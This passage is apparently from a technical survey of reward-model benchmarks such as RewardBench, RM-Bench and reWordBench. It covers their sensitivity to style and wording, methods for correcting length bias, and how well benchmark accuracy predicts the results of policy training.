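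A written comparison makes each check explicit, but even with the list, judges often failed to recognise a broken condition. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms, people scored 0.74, Gemini 3 Pro 0.68 and Qwen3-32B 0.34. Judges did better on numbers and formatting than on style and conditions tied to a situation.

### Whether the older tests are saturated

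A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. The original RewardBench has reached that point overall. In 2025, Liu and colleagues described its scores as starting to saturate, when the best earlier model in their comparison scored 95.1%. AIMS's *RewardBench* page, part of a Stanford database of test results, now lists the benchmark as saturated.

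The best classifiers are close to the ceiling on Chat Hard, but most generative judges are not. The 27B Skywork-Reward classifier scored about 90% in 2024, and there is little room to improve on that score because expert readers agreed on 94% of LLMBar pairs. Among generative judges, RightDiff (Chen and colleagues, November 2026) scored 82.6%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 87.6% with written guidance.

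Wen and colleagues ran five judges on several benchmarks and described both LLMBar and RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation. For RewardBench 2, that depends on the domain. Ten of the 15 reward models mentioned above scored more than 93% on Focus, which leaves few errors to compare. The precise instructions domain still separates the models, but its 160 items are too few to reliably detect differences of a few points.

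### Comparisons that start from the same language model

The models in these rankings differ in size, training data and underlying language model, any of which could hide the effect of writing. Two models built on Qwen 2.5 7B allow a rough comparison. The classifier that Malik and colleagues trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs scored 83.4% on Focus and 31.9% on precise instructions. The version of RM-R1 scored 70.8% and 36.7% in tests by Yue and colleagues. The classifier scored much higher on Focus, and the difference on precise instructions is small enough to be chance. However, the two models were trained differently, and Yue and colleagues used only part of each domain in their tests.

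Wu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison when they tested the parts of their hybrid judge separately. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to give an immediate verdict of A or B and another to reason first. A third version learned to give immediate verdicts and then to reason. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts only | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
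| Reasoning only | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| Immediate verdicts, then reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

Reasoning made no difference on RewardBench, where answers are easier to tell apart, but helped on the two harder tests. The best results came from training on both tasks, so some of the hybrid's advantage may come from the extra training. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the version trained only to reason scored 55.1% on JudgeBench, about 12 points below immediate verdicts, because it often failed to reach a verdict.

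Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a classifier and a generative judge from the same 3B Llama model and the same preference labels. The generative judge ranked answers clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But it was also trained on the annotators' written explanations, and the classifier was not, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge's advantage came from writing or from the extra information.

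In another comparison, the training method made a large difference. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests judges of creative writing at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the reference labels more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, while the others were trained to copy the correct verdict. A reasoning judge with 4 billion weights scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. Reasoning at length can therefore help little if a judge's training doesn't reward correct verdicts.

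None of these experiments includes reported results on prompts that differ only slightly. The closest result is on instruction following, where LatentRM scored nearly nine points below a classifier with the same base model and data.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would train three models from the same language model on the same preference pairs, without written explanations from people or other models. The first would be a classifier that scores each answer separately. The second would read both answers and immediately choose one, and the third would read both and reason in writing before choosing. The second model is necessary because a judge that reasons in writing usually also sees both answers, and either the reasoning or seeing both answers could help it notice a small change in the request.

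The test would need newly written pairs of prompts that differ only slightly, each with a good answer that is wrong for the other prompt. Every model would judge both answers under both prompts, so a scorer that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50%. Some pairs should differ in topic, others in a number or an exact constraint. The writers should vary which answer is more polished, have people check the labels, and avoid using any model's results to filter the items. If two models disagreed on one verdict in ten, about 900 independent verdicts would usually be enough to detect a difference of three percentage points in accuracy.

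Equal computing power is the hardest condition to meet. Wu and colleagues' 8B judge takes more than 200 times as long to give a reasoned verdict as an immediate one. Researchers could give the other two models the same time by averaging the verdicts of many separately trained copies, and could also match the total computation used in training. Reporting accuracy at several amounts of computation would show whether any advantage for reasoning remains when the other models get the same resources.

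If the judge that writes out its reasoning did best under these conditions, especially on exact constraints, the writing would probably be the reason. If both judges beat the classifier by the same amount, the benefit would come from seeing the answers together. If all three scored about the same, developers would have little reason to use written reasoning for this kind of error, and the training pairs and underlying language model would matter more.

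## Whether correct judgements survive changes of wording and style

A reward model can rank two answers correctly because it responds to the difference that matters, or because the right answer happens to be longer or more neatly formatted. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers distinguish them by changing the wording or style of the pairs while preserving the important difference, then checking whether the model's rankings change.

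### Three styles for each answer

One prompt in the RM-Bench benchmark asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The right answer describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and a wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *RM-Bench* that a classifier with eight billion weights scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, a much larger change than the error made.

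GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers in the benchmark, so the wrong ones don't come from a stronger model, as they often do in LLMBar. For general chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several attempts at each problem and kept one right and one wrong, so the two can differ in much more than one detail. Each safety pair contains an answer and a refusal. The refusal is right if the request is harmful and wrong if the question is harmless but sounds alarming.

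GPT-4o's usual style is detailed, with headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had it strip out the formatting to make a second version, then summarise that to make a third. In chat, the short versions average about 40 tokens and the formatted ones more than 400. Three styles of right answer and three of wrong answer make nine comparisons. The table gives the accuracy in chat, in per cent, of a classifier called FsfairX:

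| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer short | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Right answer detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Right answer formatted | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

Easy accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the richer style, and is 93.3% here. Normal accuracy averages the cells on the diagonal, where the styles match, and is 72.1%. Hard accuracy averages the cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style, and is 18.6%.

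A scorer that judged style alone would get 100% on easy pairs, 0% on hard pairs and about 50% on normal ones. A hard score below 50% therefore shows that style outweighs correctness, but the model may still detect the errors. FsfairX evidently detected many of them, since it was right 83.6% of the time when both answers were short. Normal accuracy measures error detection best, although the paired answers don't match perfectly in style. In chat, for example, the detailed wrong answers are about 15% longer than the detailed right ones.

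### RM-Bench scores in 2024 and since

The first results showed that models with similar overall accuracy could differ greatly in their response to style:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM (7B) | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

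Skywork-Reward had the highest overall score of nearly 40 models, but got only 28.4% of the hard pairs right in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR, a chat model scored as an implicit reward model, did better on hard pairs than on easy ones. It apparently preferred plain answers, like the small Qwen chat models that did well on LLMBar. A high score on hard pairs therefore doesn't prove good judgement unless the model also does well on easy ones.

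In mathematics and code, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron gave largely overlapping correctness scores to right and wrong answers. It scores verbosity separately, which should keep length from affecting the correctness scores. Style can't be the only problem in these two areas, because the model often failed to detect the error.

Liu and colleagues also compared classifiers with implicit models trained on the same four sets of preferences. The implicit models scored 2 to 5 points higher overall, but they did worse than the classifiers when the researchers left out the reference model and used only the trained model's probabilities. The reference model may help because both models assign high probability to polished text, so dividing one probability by the other cancels part of this effect.

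Scores have risen a great deal since then. By early 2026, Wu and colleagues' 8B judge from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* had reached 88.2% overall. BR-RM, a 14B judge that also reasons in writing, scored 85.9%, and the best Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier in their comparison scored 82.6%. They found that reasoning judges did better than classifiers on hard pairs and worse on easy ones. LatentRM showed the same pattern against its matching classifier.

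A reward model that scores high on an older benchmark can still be swayed by style. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that the 70B classifier INF-ORM scored 96.6% on their selection of RewardBench pairs but 52.4% on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

### Rewording the prompt and the answers

RM-Bench changes the style of one answer relative to the other. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) instead alters both answers in the same way, or only the prompt, so the better answer should stay better. It applies 28 such changes to RewardBench's pairs. Nine use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or putting the prompt into a simple cipher. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. The other nine are specific to code, mathematics or safety,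 and some of these are designed to mislead the model.

The researchers tested seven classifiers and four generative models, all among the best on RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after six of the changes. The starting figures vary because each change applies to a different set of pairs:

| Change | Skywork-Reward (8B) | InternLM2 (20B) | Skywork-Critic (70B, generative) | GPT-4o (generative) |
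|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around each text | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 | 88 → 87 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 91 → 84 | 88 → 76 | 92 → 88 | 85 → 82 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 | 85 → 79 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 | 85 → 76 |
| Prompt in cipher | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 | 88 → 79 |
| Code with remarks that misstate its quality | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 | 99 → 69 |

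Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of all eleven models by 7 to 16 points. Misleading comments in the code pushed most of them well below 50%, although the comments didn't change how the code ran. Both changes affected generative judges too. One classifier with eight billion parameters improved from 71% to 83% when the researchers added meaningless phrases to every text. Those phrases couldn't help a model tell a good answer from a bad one, so the gain is as much a sign of unstable scoring as a loss would be.

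The cipher result suggests that Skywork-Reward does not neglect the prompt entirely. The cipher shifts each letter of the prompt 13 places through the alphabet and leaves the answers unchanged, so a model that ignored the prompt would have kept its accuracy. Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell by 25 points. It still ranked 66% of the pairs correctly, perhaps because the answers alone often show which is better.

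Some of the lost accuracy arises because the rewording changed the meaning of the pairs. Wu and colleagues translated texts into Spanish and back five times, which turned a request to name two ocean animals into the statement "It names two animal species that live in the ocean." An automatic paraphrase can also drop the detail that made one answer better. The researchers checked samples by hand but acknowledge that they can't guarantee the meaning stayed the same. The results for quotation marks and swapped letters are easier to interpret because a reader can still see exactly what the original texts were.

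### A formatting clue in the mathematics pairs

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final result in a box, using a standard typesetting command, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore rank all 447 pairs correctly by detecting the box, without assessing the mathematics.

When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged, the Skywork-Reward classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. At least 22% of its judgements, or about 100 pairs, therefore depended on the format. The 27B version's accuracy fell from 91% to 71%, and GPT-4o's from 79% to 59%. GPT-4o is a general chat model, so it probably didn't learn the preference from pairs like these. Boxed results are common in worked solutions to competition problems, and a model trained on many of them may associate the box with careful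 work.

Swapping the formats turns the box into a clue for the wrong solution. If the box is as misleading after the swap as it was helpful before, the classifier's accuracy without any clue would be between 73% and 95%. InternLM2, with 20 billion weights, scored 94% before the swap and 95% after. A model that scores high on the original pairs may therefore be good at checking solutions, but those pairs can't show which models are.

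### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues trained one on answers that people had rated, together with a machine-written paraphrase y′ of each answer y. In simplified form, the loss was:

loss = [s(x, y) − rating]² + α × [s(x, y) − s(x, y′)]²

The first term penalises a wrong score and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. With α set to 10, a difference of 0.2 between those scores adds the same penalty as a rating error of about 0.63. The second term alone would be useless, since a model could reduce it to zero by giving every answer the same score.

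The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench's Chat Hard section:

| Training | Original pairs | Changed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 70.6 | 54.1 |
| Paraphrases as extra rated examples | 67.5 | 54.6 |
| Penalty for different scores | 66.4 | 57.7 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the changed pairs, from about 17 points to about 9. But slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the changed pairs rose by 3.6.

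The penalty also did little to reduce the effect of paraphrasing itself, and most of its benefit came on other kinds of change. Paraphrasing lowered the ordinary model's score on Chat Hard by 6.6 points and the retrained model's by 6.4. Since the retrained model started lower, it probably ranked about 60% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, compared with about 64% for the ordinary model.

The 4.2-point decline in Chat Hard amounts to only about 19 of its 456 pairs, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell in the other three sections. Wu and colleagues give more weight to the changed pairs because scores on the original pairs can reflect overfitting to the benchmark. That is a good reason to discount the mathematics scores. It is less persuasive for Chat Hard's LLMBar pairs, where a small difference in content decides the label and nobody has found a formatting clue like the one in the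 mathematics pairs.

### Looking inside the model

If some internal features respond to wording and others to content, it might be possible to switch off the ones that respond to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, published in May 2026, tests this with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a model's hidden representation as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any given text.

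*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly. An automated search then rewords both answers and tries to reverse the ranking while keeping their meaning. For the Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the search succeeded on 41% of the correctly ranked pairs from a safety dataset. This is a worst-case rate, since ordinary paraphrases aren't chosen for their effect on the score.

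A small classifier given the autoencoder's features could tell reversed pairs from the originals 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for one given the raw hidden representation. The first classifier may partly have learned to recognise the writing of GPT-4o, which reworded the answers. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% when another chat model, Claude, reworded them.

In the 4B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, suppressing the 200 features most increased by rewording corrected 44% of the reversed rankings in a test set but made 23% of the previously correct rankings wrong. It also reduced the model's score on RewardBench 2's Focus domain from 96.4% to 59.4% and its score on precise instructions from 45.0% to 29.4%.

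The Focus score fell to between 56% and 59% in all four versions of the experiment, although the researchers had chosen the features from different datasets and kinds of change. The method replaces the model's hidden representation with the autoencoder's approximation of it, which loses information, and this may have caused most of the drop. The result therefore does not establish that features sensitive to wording also help the model recognise an answer to the wrong request.

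A control experiment on a different reward model also casts doubt on the role of the selected features. Suppressing them corrected 35.4% of the rankings that paraphrasing had reversed, compared with 34.8% for 200 random features. The search stops as soon as a ranking reverses, so the two scores are probably close together and almost any disturbance could restore the correct ranking. The selected features did clearly better than random ones against cruder kinds of tampering, such as adding a phrase that praises the worse answer.

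Another method left the model unchanged and trained a small correction to its score from the same features. In the 4B model, this corrected 33% of the reversed rankings but made about 6% of the others wrong. The Focus score stayed at 96.6%.

### Removing the preference for length and format

Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare three corrections meant to remove specific preferences without retraining. The simplest subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters in an answer. The second estimates how scores vary with length across many answers, then subtracts that trend. Their own method finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or words shared with the prompt. It then holds those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity.

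Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the training instead. They first trained a classifier on about 74,500 of the Skywork pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. For this they sampled many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and used the relation:

effect of a training pair = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

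Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the altered copies that do badly on a training pair also do badly on hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should lower the hard loss. The researchers chose weights that should raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss, reversed the labels of the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, and retrained the model.

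The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in per cent:

| Model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | estimated length trend | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | neurons held at median | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
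| Gemma 2 9B | reweighted pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | reweighted by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 |

A successful correction should lower the easy score somewhat, although Shinoda and colleagues treat a lower score as a drawback. A scorer that ignored style would get about the same result in all three columns, which for FsfairX would be roughly 76%. The length-trend correction went too far, because the corrected model did better on hard pairs than on easy ones and so had come to favour plain answers. Holding neurons at their median avoided that problem but barely changed the hard score, which fell by 0.8 points for FsfairX and rose by 1.9 for a second model.

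Normal accuracy changed little under any of these methods, from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.4, even where hard accuracy rose by 14 or 30. So the corrections changed how much style counted without making the models much better at detecting errors. SteerRM, another method from 2026, suppresses internal features related to formatting. Wang and colleagues report that on one model it raised hard accuracy by 10.3 points but lowered easy accuracy by 5.5 and normal accuracy by 0.2.

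The researchers also used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the effect of the reweighting. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, though they consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with the simple version and by 4.3 points with the version that set separate targets for each subject.

### Ignoring some changes and noticing others

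Researchers expect a reward model to keep its ranking when a change to a pair doesn't matter (invariance) and to reverse it when the change makes the other answer better (sensitivity). A model can do either without the other. On *RMGAP*, for instance, the implicit models were fairly consistent when the request was paraphrased but chose the right answer little more often than chance.

Training a reward model to ignore superficial differences can also make it miss differences that matter. One part of RM-Bench has harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right answer explains how, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. After Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs to reduce the influence of style, accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2% in the easy comparisons and from 92.2% to 75.4% in the normal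 ones.

The researchers traced much of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs teach a model to avoid needless refusals, but also that longer answers are better, which is often false. Reweighting reduced their average weight from 1 to 0.27 and reversed the labels of about 27% of them. The model therefore lost much of the useful lesson about refusals along with the misleading one about length.

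The conflict was partly avoidable. When Wang and colleagues restored the full weight of those 2,112 pairs, the loss on the easy comparisons shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and overall hard accuracy still rose by 14.6 points. The model needed examples that separated length from helpfulness, and removing the influence of length everywhere could not supply them.

Paraphrase training carries a similar risk, because a harmless rewording and a serious error may both change only one or two words. Making a model less sensitive to small changes in wording may also make it less sensitive to such errors. The lower Chat Hard score on original pairs in *reWordBench* is consistent with this, though other effects of the penalty could explain it. One safeguard is to train on both kinds of change together, as CROME does by combining altered answers that should win or lose with others that should tie.

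A different approach is to train only on changes that the model gets wrong. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used a reward model's scores to guide the generation of answers it would misjudge, then added them to its training data with the right labels. On two safety datasets, the retrained models were on average more robust to padding, misspelling and similar changes, and were no less accurate on ordinary pairs. Those pairs mostly contrast harmful answers with harmless ones, a much larger difference than one wrong word in an otherwise correct answer.

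## Whether these errors affect the models trained on the scores

A reward model's test errors matter in practice only if they change the policy that developers train with its scores or the answers that developers select with those scores. To learn whether they do, researchers have trained policies with different reward models and compared the results with the reward models' test scores. The findings conflict, partly because a reward model's usefulness for training depends on more than its accuracy.

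### Why the errors might not matter

Reward models do worst on tests whose answers a policy may rarely write, such as LLMBar's Neighbor subset. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object that pairs made by altering an answer or its prompt to force an error are unlike those a reward model scores during policy training. Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, along with chat models' right and wrong answers to problems that a program can check.

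They also measured whether test scores predict training results. They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had written 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer with the highest score became the chosen one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that produces implicit reward models. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors compared the nine chatbots and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes:

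| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-RM (8B) | 1200 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward (27B) | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Arena scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best chatbot led the worst by 44 points, so it would win about 56% of their contests. Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the chatbot. Two of those four were the Skywork-Reward classifiers, which both scored above 92% on RewardBench. Among these top reward models, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench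 scores and Arena scores.

Nine reward models are too few to establish that pattern firmly. With nine points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and these nine had similar RewardBench scores. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't gradually discover new answers that the reward model overrates. PPE's own scores correlated with the Arena scores at 0.77, rising to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. But they used the same nine models to pick the best predictors from many, and both sets of votes came from Chatbot Arena, so the correlation would probably be lower elsewhere.

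PPE also contains evidence that hard pairs can occur without being designed. In one part, chat models answered requests with conditions that a program can check. Each pair consists of two answers from the same model, one that met the conditions and one that failed them through the model's own mistake. None of the nine reward models ranked more than 64% of the pairs correctly, and a scorer based on length alone got 52%. Policies write near misses, meaning answers that narrowly fail the request, and reward models often misjudge them.

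### Two chatbots trained on Stack Exchange questions

The most direct evidence that such errors carry over comes from Shen and colleagues. They trained two chatbots from LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning on questions from Stack Exchange. One used an ordinary reward model, and the other used a reward model trained on examples in the Contrast Instructions format, which pairs similar prompts with different answers. People then rated both chatbots' answers to 500 questions, giving 0% for no, 50% for partly or unsure and 100% for yes. GPT-4 also marked the chatbots out of ten on MT-Bench:

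| Reward model | Relevant | Useful | Factually correct | MT-Bench, one turn | MT-Bench, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 3.44 | 2.39 |
| Trained on similar prompts | 92.2% | 57.8% | 50.0% | 3.89 | 3.18 |

Only the gain in usefulness, 6.9 points, was clearly larger than chance would explain (p < 0.01). One would expect a gain there, since both chatbots nearly always stayed on topic and "useful" meant that the response directly answered the question. One user asked whether "lemonade" is countable and whether "Could you please bring me a lemonade?" is acceptable. The ordinary chatbot answered that one can't refer to a single glass that way, then added that people usually order "a lemonade" in a restaurant. The other chatbot explained that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade.

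The experiment has no control for the extra training. A reward model trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs might have improved the chatbot too. Shen and colleagues also compared only one chatbot of each kind, so their significance test covers variation among questions but not among training runs.

### Policies trained with four reward models

Liu and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RM-Bench, which tests whether they detect small errors and resist the influence of style, with the results of four policies. Each policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, and had its own reward model, trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. Across mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between the reward models' scores and the policies' gains was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51)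 for the original RewardBench.

Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The 12 data points come from only four reward models. Liu and colleagues also used accuracy on hard pairs for mathematics and safety but on normal pairs for code, because answers containing code tend to share one format. That choice is reasonable, but a different one might have given a different correlation. In chat, policies trained with the reward models that did better on hard pairs had test results that depended less on length and formatting, but this comparison also had only four cases.

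A larger experiment suggests that a benchmark predicts training results when it tests what the policy will have to do. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. For generative judges, the reasons behind a verdict may also matter. *R-Align* (2026) found that the share of correct verdicts predicted training results only weakly, while a score that also accounted for the judge's reasons correlated with those results at 0.947 on HelpSteer3.

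### Selecting answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-16 sampling, the chat model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the selected answers. Scores on Focus, the RewardBench 2 domain with answers to slightly different requests, correlated less strongly with that accuracy. As Malik and colleagues point out, none of the seven tests directly measures the skill that Focus tests, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that errors on Focus are harmless.

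Selection can also turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose a policy answers the question about the cube with the general formula instead of "96" only 5% of the time, and the reward model always scores the formula higher. If the reward model selects the best of 16 answers, users will see the formula 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Even if the policy wrote the formula only 1% of the time, users would see it 15% of the time. Sceptics therefore need to show more than that a policy seldom writes such answers.

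For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model by PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. It started at 54.1:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
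| Two built on Tulu, trained on Skywork pairs only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models. But in the first group, scoring 19 points higher on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best answers, yet they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the training with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

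The mismatch can occur even between related models. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The Llama-based reward models were also good at choosing among the Tulu model's answers, so poor initial ranking is an unlikely cause. Malik and colleagues did not establish the mechanism, but they found that reward models tend to favour answers from the model they are built on or from related models. PPO could therefore have pushed the Tulu policy towards text that resembled Llama's without being better. Best-of-16 sampling limits this risk because every answer comes from the unchanged policy.

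Four of the Tulu-based reward models allow a closer look at errors on similar requests:

| Training pairs | Focus (%) | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu, one pass | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, three passes | 62.2 | 60.2 |
| Skywork, one pass | 82.6 | 58.5 |
| Skywork, two passes | 93.7 | 57.0 |

The best policy was trained with the reward model that was worst at rejecting answers to a different request. This supports the sceptics, but the comparison is confounded. PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection, which the Skywork-trained models had not seen, and Malik and colleagues attribute those models' poorer results to this. An average over nine general tasks may also hide a change in how closely the policy follows requests.

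### Two reward models with the same ranking

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed depends on how far apart the scores of the policy's likely answers are. Suppose a policy answers the cube question with "96" 20% of the time and with the formula almost all the rest of the time. Two reward models score its answers as follows:

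| Answer | Probability | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "96" | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| General formula | 80% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated text | almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both rank the answers correctly and use the same range, from −1 to 1, so they have the same accuracy and would select the same answer in best-of-N sampling. In a simple policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, and no penalty, reinforcement learning changes that number by:

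step size × probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

With reward model 1, the average score is 0.2, so the change for "96" is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the change for the formula is −0.16. With reward model 2, the average is 0.92, and the changes are only 0.016 and −0.016. After one step of size 1, the probability of "96" is 25.6% with reward model 1 and 20.5% with reward model 2. If the steps are small, training with reward model 2 takes ten times as many steps to reach any given probability.

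The variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is 0.16 for reward model 1 and 0.0016 for reward model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A variance 100 times smaller therefore raises the minimum time by a factor of about 4.6, and in this example the actual time rises by a factor of ten. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale the scores for each prompt, which would remove the difference in an example this simple, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions apply to language models trained with GRPO.

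They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. To make a sixth, they squeezed ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the six, along with ArmoRM itself:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other answers (%) |
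|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The variance of a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy improves. The accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed together improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, using one imperfect reward model raised ArmoRM's scores faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the true improvement was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, since only six reward models were compared and one was designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy affects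 whether the policy changes in the right direction. With longer training, the policies trained on imperfect scores stopped improving sooner, and some can get worse.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers but nearly equal scores to another's. This could be another reason the Llama-based reward models trained the Tulu policy poorly, though Malik and colleagues did not report the variance of those models' scores.

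Pairwise accuracy hides this problem, especially on hard pairs. A reward model that scores the right answer about Schrödinger's cat just 0.01 above the wrong one gets full credit on a benchmark, but such a small gap would do little to move a policy toward the right answer.

### Near misses that earn good scores

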